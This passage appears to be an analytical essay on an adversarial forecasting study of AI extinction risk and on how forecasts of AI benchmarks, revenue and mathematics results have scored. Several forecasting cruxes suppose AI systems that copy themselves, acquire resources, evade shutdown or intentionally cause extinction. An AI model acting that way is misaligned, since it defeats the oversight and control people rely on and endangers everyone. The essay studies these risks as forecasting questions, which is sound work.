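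The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and had argued their case well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended most of them. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public records in short-range forecasting, so the disagreement wasn't simply between good forecasters and AI specialists.

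Over eight weeks, the participants debated on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls with someone from the other side every two weeks. The skeptics also read a series of essays on the importance of AI and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's and excludes a future in which billions of people live permanently under AI control.

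| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved toward the concerned group's view. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the skeptics' arguments seem to explain little of this change. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had become more hopeful because politicians and the public were taking the risk seriously. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and a fifth gave no reason. The sixth had learned more about how often other species died out after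 humans appeared, which might have come from the debate.

The project had no comparison group that made forecasts over the same eight weeks without debating, so Rosenberg and colleagues can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the news. They have to rely on what participants said about their own reasons.

### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations for the disagreement. One is that the two sides hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested this about the XPT, and Field favors a similar explanation for his own survey.

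At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group correctly reported that skeptics think that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for alarm is mostly theoretical. The skeptics correctly reported that the concerned group thinks alignment is hard, progress is fast, and competition makes developers careless.

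However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Nate Soares made the same objection to Carlsmith's chain. The concerned group's summary had no separate entry for the skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to be that dangerous, although timing was one of the biggest differences between the groups.

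Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right. The skeptics worked on the project for a median of 80 hours, against 31 for the concerned group, so the project was a much better test of whether the case for concern would persuade skeptics than of the reverse. It was certainly a better test than the five-minute readings in Field's experiment. But the institute had picked skeptics who still gave low estimates after months of debate in the XPT, so the pool probably excluded anyone the arguments could easily persuade.

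### What a crux is worth

A second explanation is that the two sides expect different things in the next few years. If so, some early event ought to narrow their disagreement. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

To value a crux, the researchers ask how likely it is and what the person's estimate of the catastrophe would be if it happened. In an example from the report, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening, and her estimate would fall to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The two possibilities average out to her current estimate:

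0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

They have to. If she expected to be less worried in 2030, on average, she should already be less worried now.

The value of information is how much knowing the answer would be expected to improve her forecast of the catastrophe. The researchers measure this with a logarithmic score, which treats a change from 0.1% to 0.2% as more important than one from 15% to 18%. When an estimate moves from p to q, the expected gain is

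q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With logarithms to base 10, this is about 0.054 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives a value of about 0.013. Learning for certain whether AI will cause the catastrophe would have a value of 0.244 for her, so the crux provides about 5% of the maximum. That was typical of the concerned participants' best cruxes. The skeptics' best cruxes typically provided almost 10% of the maximum, but their maximum was much smaller because they were already nearly certain of the answer.

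The table shows the median answers for some of the cruxes. Before considering any of them, the medians for catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
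| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in theory | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for a year or more | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
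| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

Very different events would change the two groups' minds. A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but make no difference to the typical skeptic, who never thought the theoretical problem was strong evidence of danger. Skeptics would respond to demonstrations, such as an AI that evades shutdown, but they considered these very unlikely. Their low estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later putting it at 1%, because that chance alone contributes 0.1% to her current estimate.

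### The best crux closes 5% of the gap

A related measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer two people can expect their estimates to become once they learn the answer to a question. The best short-term crux by this measure was the first one in the table, whether METR or a similar group would find those three abilities in AI by the end of 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair of participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, began at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. Yael would rise to 30.5% if the testers found the abilities and fall to 19.4% if they didn't. Blake would stay within a few hundredths of a point of 0.2% either way. Both thought the abilities would probably not turn up, so they could expect the gap between them to shrink by about one percentage point, or 5%.

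This crux would help narrow the disagreement between Blake and Yael mainly because Yael would become less worried if seven years passed without the abilities appearing. If the abilities did appear, the two would disagree more than before. The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but a very large gap would remain.

Resolving some cruxes would widen the disagreement. For example, both groups think the named alignment researchers probably won't halve their estimates. In that case, concerned participants will become somewhat more worried, and most skeptics won't change their views.

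The 5% is the share of disagreement that one crux was expected to remove between a typical pair of people, not a limit on how much anyone can learn by 2030. For another pair, the same crux was expected to remove 23%. The researchers also didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together, which could matter far more than any one of them.

The conditional estimates are also shaky. The institute asked about the two AI disasters twice. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median risk given the disasters was 37%, well above their starting point. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, well below their starting point. One of them answered 90% and another 6%. Such disasters could be evidence that AI is dangerous, or could frighten governments into acting in time, and the participants apparently hadn't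 settled which effect would be larger. Most of the concerned group also said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of growing political interest in AI.

Both groups' risk estimates would change little if AI made a breakthrough in mathematics. The institute asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the then unsolved problems on the Millennium Prize list or David Hilbert's list from 1900. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance was 10%, and the skeptics' was 20%. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The skeptics' was 0.12% if AI solved one and 0.10% if it didn't.

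### Similar fears, different centuries

The third explanation is about the longer term, and the evidence for it is better. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three of them said it would never happen.

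The skeptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that physical skills would lag behind mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale.

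| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% instead of 30% because they are medians.)

The two groups are almost equally pessimistic about the next thousand years, but the concerned group expects the harm this century and the skeptics mostly expect it later. This agreement makes "skeptic" a slightly misleading name, and several skeptics said they considered even a 1% risk high. But the agreement depends on a very broad list of outcomes, including widespread misery that humans cause by misusing AI. Two people can both give 35% for the whole list while one is thinking of extinction and the other of a dictatorship.

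The groups disagreed mainly about what AI systems would try to do by themselves. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the skeptics' was 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. Skeptics thought that an AI could have any of a huge number of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. Concerned participants replied that instrumental convergence would make many of those goals dangerous.

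Even if both groups observed the same event, they might still disagree about the risk. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. But when the institute asked all 22 participants what such growth would mean for the risk, ten said the risk would be higher, eight said it would be lower and four said it would be the same. Some thought the growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

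### Where each side starts

The last explanation is that the two sides disagree about more than AI. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity very unlikely. The concerned participants tended to start from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans spread. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI will destroy a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it was that humans will go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

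The reference class problem makes this disagreement very hard to settle. Each starting point is a rule of thumb based on real cases, and no one has shown that either is the right one for AI. People on each side keep their starting estimate unless the other side gives them a reason to change it. Skeptics start near zero and find only theories in favor of a higher number, while concerned participants start high and hear only that the future is hard to predict. Both can therefore follow every step of the other's reasoning without changing their estimates.

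The groups also differed in how much they trusted theory. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on arguments with many logical steps. Skeptics thought such arguments usually turn out wrong because the world is complicated, and some mentioned the Y2K bug, which was predicted to cause a computer disaster but did little damage.

The cruxes about other people's opinions provide some numerical support. The skeptics' most informative short-term question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group's was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the alignment researchers' views wouldn't have changed their estimates at all. One explained, "They seem to think very differently to me". Participants probably assumed that people whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only for a good reason,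 and didn't assume the same of the other side. Rosenberg and colleagues don't think participants were planning to copy their friends.

Exchanging arguments adds little in disputes of this kind, because the two sides disagree about how much an argument should count. Differing worldviews are therefore the most convincing of the four explanations, although the evidence for this one is the least systematic. The researchers drew it from participants' comments and didn't test it with a separate measure.

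One reader of the institute's announcement raised the good objection that the concerned participants may trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which would be special pleading rather than a worldview. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why and can't just point to the record, as someone who predicts continuity can. A third accepted this but said it doesn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough.

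That last point has some force, but less than it seems to. The skeptics' records come mostly from questions about the next year or two, and the institute chose these skeptics because the arguments hadn't persuaded them before. Several concerned participants were also good forecasters, and the skeptics' arguments didn't persuade them. A direct test would be to give both groups a disputed question unrelated to AI and see whether they divide in the same way. Rosenberg and colleagues propose similar research.

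### How much 22 people can show

The institute picked its participants because they disagreed, so the medians of 0.12% and 20% don't measure how common either view is. Each side had 11 people, so one or two different recruits could have changed the ranking of the cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that many of the cruxes can't be reliably distinguished in value, and that people within each group often disagreed about what a given event would mean.

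Selection may also have made both groups more stubborn than usual. In the XPT, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Among the experts, 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. People who have built careers or friendships around a view have more to lose by abandoning it. Personality might also matter. The skeptics in the smaller project put in more hours and met more deadlines, and some reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to unusual ideas. The institute didn't measure either trait.

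People in other fields also often fail to change their opponents' minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had run studies together and so had new results to respond to, whereas the AI forecasters had only each other's reasons and that spring's news.

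## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

The forecasts from one of the first serious attempts to predict AI test scores were much too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes to forecasters for predicting the best scores AI would reach on several tests over the next four years. The tests included MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The forecasters expected the record on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it rose to 50.3%. They expected a record of 57.1% on MMLU, and it was 67.5%. They hadn't expected AI to solve half of the MATH problems until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly fast.

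### Four AI questions in the XPT

The XPT ran until October 2022, so its participants could have learned from that miss, but they still underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions. One question concerned QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages, and the last was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42.

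| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad question shows how much the choice of scoring rule matters. The superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It is never positive, and scores closer to zero are better.

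| | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | −1.64 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | −1.07 |
| Someone who says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.30 |

Both groups scored very badly on the Brier score, with the experts only slightly better. The logarithmic score separates them more clearly because it depends on the ratio between their probabilities, and the experts' probability was 3.7 times as high. The logarithmic score also has no lower limit, so a forecaster who had given the gold medal a probability of zero would score minus infinity, compared with a Brier score of 1.

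Events to which a calibrated forecaster assigns 2.3% still happen about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone is weak evidence of poor calibration. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the questions weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. The results are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four.

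### Why simple rules beat the forecasters

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, including some about bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. The superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate over all 38. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants.

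Individual participants did no better than two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One rule is to predict no change, and the other is to extend the current trend. The median forecasts were more accurate than individual ones by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its top sixth. The medians still didn't beat the trend rule, and the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule.

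Extrapolating trends did so well, even though forecasters had underestimated AI progress, because most of the 38 questions weren't about AI. Many asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who gives such an event a 5% chance gets a small penalty each time, and the no-change rule gets none. Other questions asked about things that change slowly, and participants often expected too much change. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million.

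Participants expected too much change in climate technology and too little in AI. A rule that extends the past avoids the first mistake, and that was enough to match or beat most participants over 38 questions. This doesn't show that either rule would have beaten them on the AI questions alone, and the no-change rule would have failed completely on the Olympiad.

A median forecast is more accurate than most individual forecasts because errors in opposite directions cancel out. It can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, which is why the superforecasters' combined forecast for the Olympiad was only 2.3%.

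Discussion didn't reliably help either. In the XPT, participants forecast how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. The experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after the two groups talked. Participants who favored less than $40 million argued that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

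### FrontierMath

LEAP began in June 2025, when forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress. One of its first questions was about FrontierMath. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes the main part of this test as 300 research-level problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score in April 2025 was 19%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the median forecasts for the best score at three dates.

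| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 27% | 38% | 50% |

The record was about 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had expected it to pass 90% by the end of 2030.

For questions like this, LEAP asks each person for three figures: a median, a low figure with a 25% chance that the outcome falls below it, and a high figure with a 25% chance that the outcome exceeds it. If q is the chance attached to a figure f (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) and the outcome is y, the penalty is

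q(y − f) if y is above f, and (1 − q)(f − y) if y is below f.

For the end of 2025, the experts' typical figures were 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%. With an outcome of 40.7%, their penalties add up to

0.25 × 17.4 + 0.5 × 9.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 ≈ 9.4.

The public's figures of 20%, 27% and 35% give a total score of 16.3, while someone who expected no change and answered 19% all three times would have scored 32.6. The experts' forecast was therefore too low but still useful, since the outcome was just inside the range they considered most likely.

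Continuing the trend would have been more accurate. A straight line through the records of June 2024 (1%) and April 2025 (19%) reaches about 34% at the end of 2025. One panelist thought the record had been rising by about 5 points every couple of months, and at that pace it would have reached 40%. The median expert expected progress to slow down, and some panelists argued that the fastest progress was already over or that good training data for mathematics was too scarce.

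Scoring the later dates will be harder because the test has changed. Digital Applied (2026) reports that its developer, Epoch AI, corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, and that scores then rose for all models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the main set in the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5*. But under LEAP's terms, if Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute will try to have models tested on the original set from April 2025. On that set, an AI that solved every problem correctly could still lose points where the official answer was wrong. The official results for 2027 and 2030 could therefore be well below 94%. So far, only the 2025 forecast has an unambiguous score.

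The terms also let the institute adjust a score if a model was trained on the problems. Our World in Data notes that OpenAI helped fund FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. That access can't explain the 87%, which came from a competitor's model.

### Time horizons, revenue and AI forecasters

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

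The medians seem to extend the wrong trend. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, METR's long-run doubling time of seven months gives about 3.4 hours by the end of December, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. The more recent doubling time of four months gives about 6.4 hours. The panelists may not have done this calculation. The year isn't over, but nearly all the growth they expected by December had happened by early May.

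Revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies reached $100 billion by July.

A forecast of AI's own forecasting ability was more accurate. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver guessed that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* addressed their disagreement by extending the linear trend in AI models' scores on ForecastBench, which put parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute's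 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up.

Good Judgment disputes this, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that superforecasters still led the overall table and were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on questions taken from prediction markets. It also points out that the questions with known answers were mostly short-range and had plenty of data. The line forecast ForecastBench scores well, but whether Cowen was right about forecasting in general depends partly on long-range questions that don't have answers yet.

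### A more bullish group

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Most had found it through the site's newsletter or posts on X. Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

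| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
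| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted test scores much more accurately than the XPT's participants had, though they were forecasting only one year ahead. They were slightly too optimistic about one test and clearly too pessimistic about two.

The respondents' worst miss was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents extended the existing trend and expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, but growth sped up and revenue rose 4.8-fold.

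The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median probabilities of a higher rating were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, and the outcomes depended on one company's decisions about its own products. On weapons, many respondents doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they were wrong to doubt that a model could give beginners meaningful help, which was the other way to reach the higher rating.

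### The Millennium Prize Problems

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The experts' median probability was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In December 2024, ESPAI had asked AI researchers when AI would solve a problem of this kind, and Todd gives their median answer as about 2054.

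In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the problems, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

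The ESPAI median was therefore about 28 years too late. The typical researcher could still have thought a solution in 2026 was possible, because a median of 2054 puts half of the probability on earlier years. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting in general, and that answers to many ESPAI questions differ so widely that only a limited number can be close to the truth.

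Scoring LEAP is more complicated. For a "yes", the Clay Mathematics Institute must credibly report a solution by the deadline, and a panel of five mathematicians must then agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without the AI. Clay waits at least two years after publication, so a proof from November 2026 can't count by the end of 2027. It could count by the end of 2030, but Clay took seven years to recognize the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture.

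As a result, the same forecast for 2027 can score well or terribly depending on how the question is read. Under the official terms, the experts' 10% should get a Brier score of 0.01, and the 2% from Dan Mayland, who had read Clay's rules, should get 0.0004. If the question had been whether AI would have a correct proof by then, the scores would be 0.81 and 0.96. The experts' 10% was too high for the question as written, since a solution would have had to appear in print by the end of 2025, but much too low for the question most readers would think LEAP had asked. Many experts had probably read it that way too, though others said they were lowering their forecasts because of Clay's delay.

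The panelists' written reasons are easier to judge than their numbers. Many who gave low probabilities relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years, or argued that current AI could only recombine known techniques. One quoted Clay's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about these problems. Those who gave high probabilities often cited the remark that had swayed Mayland. In January 2025, Hassabis had suggested that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a problem that people later identified as Navier–Stokes. A different company produced a solution about 20 months after his remark.

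Hassabis's forecast was more accurate here than one based on counting past solutions, even though he had something to sell. This is because he knew about work in progress, and a count of solutions since 2000 doesn't reflect how good AI has become. Executives' statements have been less accurate in other cases, including some of the examples below.

### Scenarios graded claim by claim

A scenario is a story about the future, so it seldom contains probabilities to score. The self-assessment of *AI 2027* measures pace instead. If something predicted to take six months took twelve, the pace is 50%. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published in April 2025. *AI 2027* had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached it by October, so the pace on that item was roughly a third.

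Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised the estimate to about 75% when more data came in. At 75%, events that the scenario placed a year after publication would happen after 16 months. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a later regrade of 70% to 90%.

The 65% figure depends on how they combined the items. Combining them by category gives overall figures between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The table shows some of the items.

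| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | about $20 billion |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| China brings its AI labs and computing power together by mid-2026 | its leading companies still compete independently |

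The authors are grading their own work, and some grades depend on their own estimates. For example, they graded growth in AI's speedup of research as slower than predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start. They published each prediction and its grade in a spreadsheet, so critics can check them. The scenario described what the authors considered the most likely course of events, but their median dates were later, so reality was closer to their medians than the 75% suggests.

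In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a less formal scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026) goes through it claim by claim in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to turn into chatbots, then into models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then into agents. He expected revenue to justify training runs costing over $100 million by 2023, and he roughly predicted how much computation the largest run of 2024 would use. He also expected chatbots to talk about their feelings and companies to control what they say.

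He was much less accurate about politics and culture. He predicted a surge of AI propaganda, but it was smaller than he had feared. He thought the internet would split into separate ideological networks, such as one for a Christian coalition, and it didn't. He has said he was "probably just wrong" about AI persuasion changing people's political views.

Nardo explains the contrast by saying that technical forecasters did well by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, and that politics has no such lines. The missed prediction about China in *AI 2027* fits this explanation. But a list of hits and misses doesn't account for how hard each prediction was. "Chatbots become agents" can come true in more ways than "the internet splits into ideological networks by 2026". People also still discuss Kokotajlo's scenario because so much of it came true, while failed scenarios from 2021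 have attracted less attention. His success is therefore better evidence of his skill as a forecaster than of the value of scenario writing as a method.

### Who was too slow, and why

Todd compares several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that advances the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months to arrive.

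Superforecasters did worst in the XPT's AI results, but not on LEAP's question about time horizons, where their median was slightly above the experts'. In the same 2026 survey, they expected most of the panel to agree by 2047 that AGI exists, while the experts expected this by 2050. The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses, or LEAP's superforecasters and experts may differ from the XPT's.

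Todd writes about AI and argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that people underestimated AI fits the view he already held. To his credit, he also grades his own formal forecasts, counting three as within his stated range and two as much too slow. He admits that he gave only a 7% chance to AI solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

One of his grades is probably too harsh. He says he predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which would be a miss of more than 60 points. But LEAP's forecasts were for the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. A forecast of 32% for late 2026 would also have been well below the path implied by the experts' medians, even though he describes himself as more bullish than most. If his forecast was for the end of 2025, he missed by 9 points.

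He gives two reasons for the errors. The first is that progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. LEAP's forecasts of time horizons fit this explanation, though by April 2026 there was much more evidence for the faster trend.

His other reason is that people misread small gains on hard tests. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% might count that as two points of progress and expect the next step from 10% to be 12%. In odds, the score went from 1 to 49 to 1 to 24, which is about a doubling, and doubling the odds from 10%, or 1 to 9, gives 18%. The difference between counting in points and counting in odds is large when scores are low and much smaller in the middle of the scale. From April to December 2025, the FrontierMath record rose from 19% to 41%. Continuing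 that rise for another nine months gives about 64% if measured in percentage points and 68% if measured in odds. The record in September 2026 was 94%, well above both, though some of that may come from Epoch AI's corrections.

Forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress in some areas, but Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

### Forecasts that came too fast

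AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted only one as correct, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were all too fast:

- Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within about five years.
- Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
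- Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

One success in five may be compatible with Todd's conclusion, although it sounds like the opposite. By its own description, the ledger records the "loudest" predictions, and people notice extreme predictions more. It also marks a forecast as wrong if it comes true late, whereas Todd asks how late. A prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 can therefore be a miss on the ledger and still fit his rule of thumb.

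Vague wording makes these grades less reliable. The ledger counts Altman's prediction about agents as a miss. *AI 2027* made a similar prediction, that AI systems in 2025 would work more like employees. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it as fairly accurate because companies had begun using coding agents on a large scale. Neither verdict is clearly wrong, because neither prediction included a threshold for the number of agents or the amount of work.

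The predictions that were too fast tend to be about AI replacing people or surpassing them at everything, while those that were too slow are mostly about scores on a defined test, revenue or solving a stated problem. SWE-bench Verified is an exception, since both the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* overestimated the scores. Some respondents had reasoned that once scores on a test start climbing steeply, AI usually solves nearly all of it soon after, but the highest score at the end of the year was 81%.

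### Methods and the people who used them

The table sets some of the forecasts beside the methods behind them.

| Method | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
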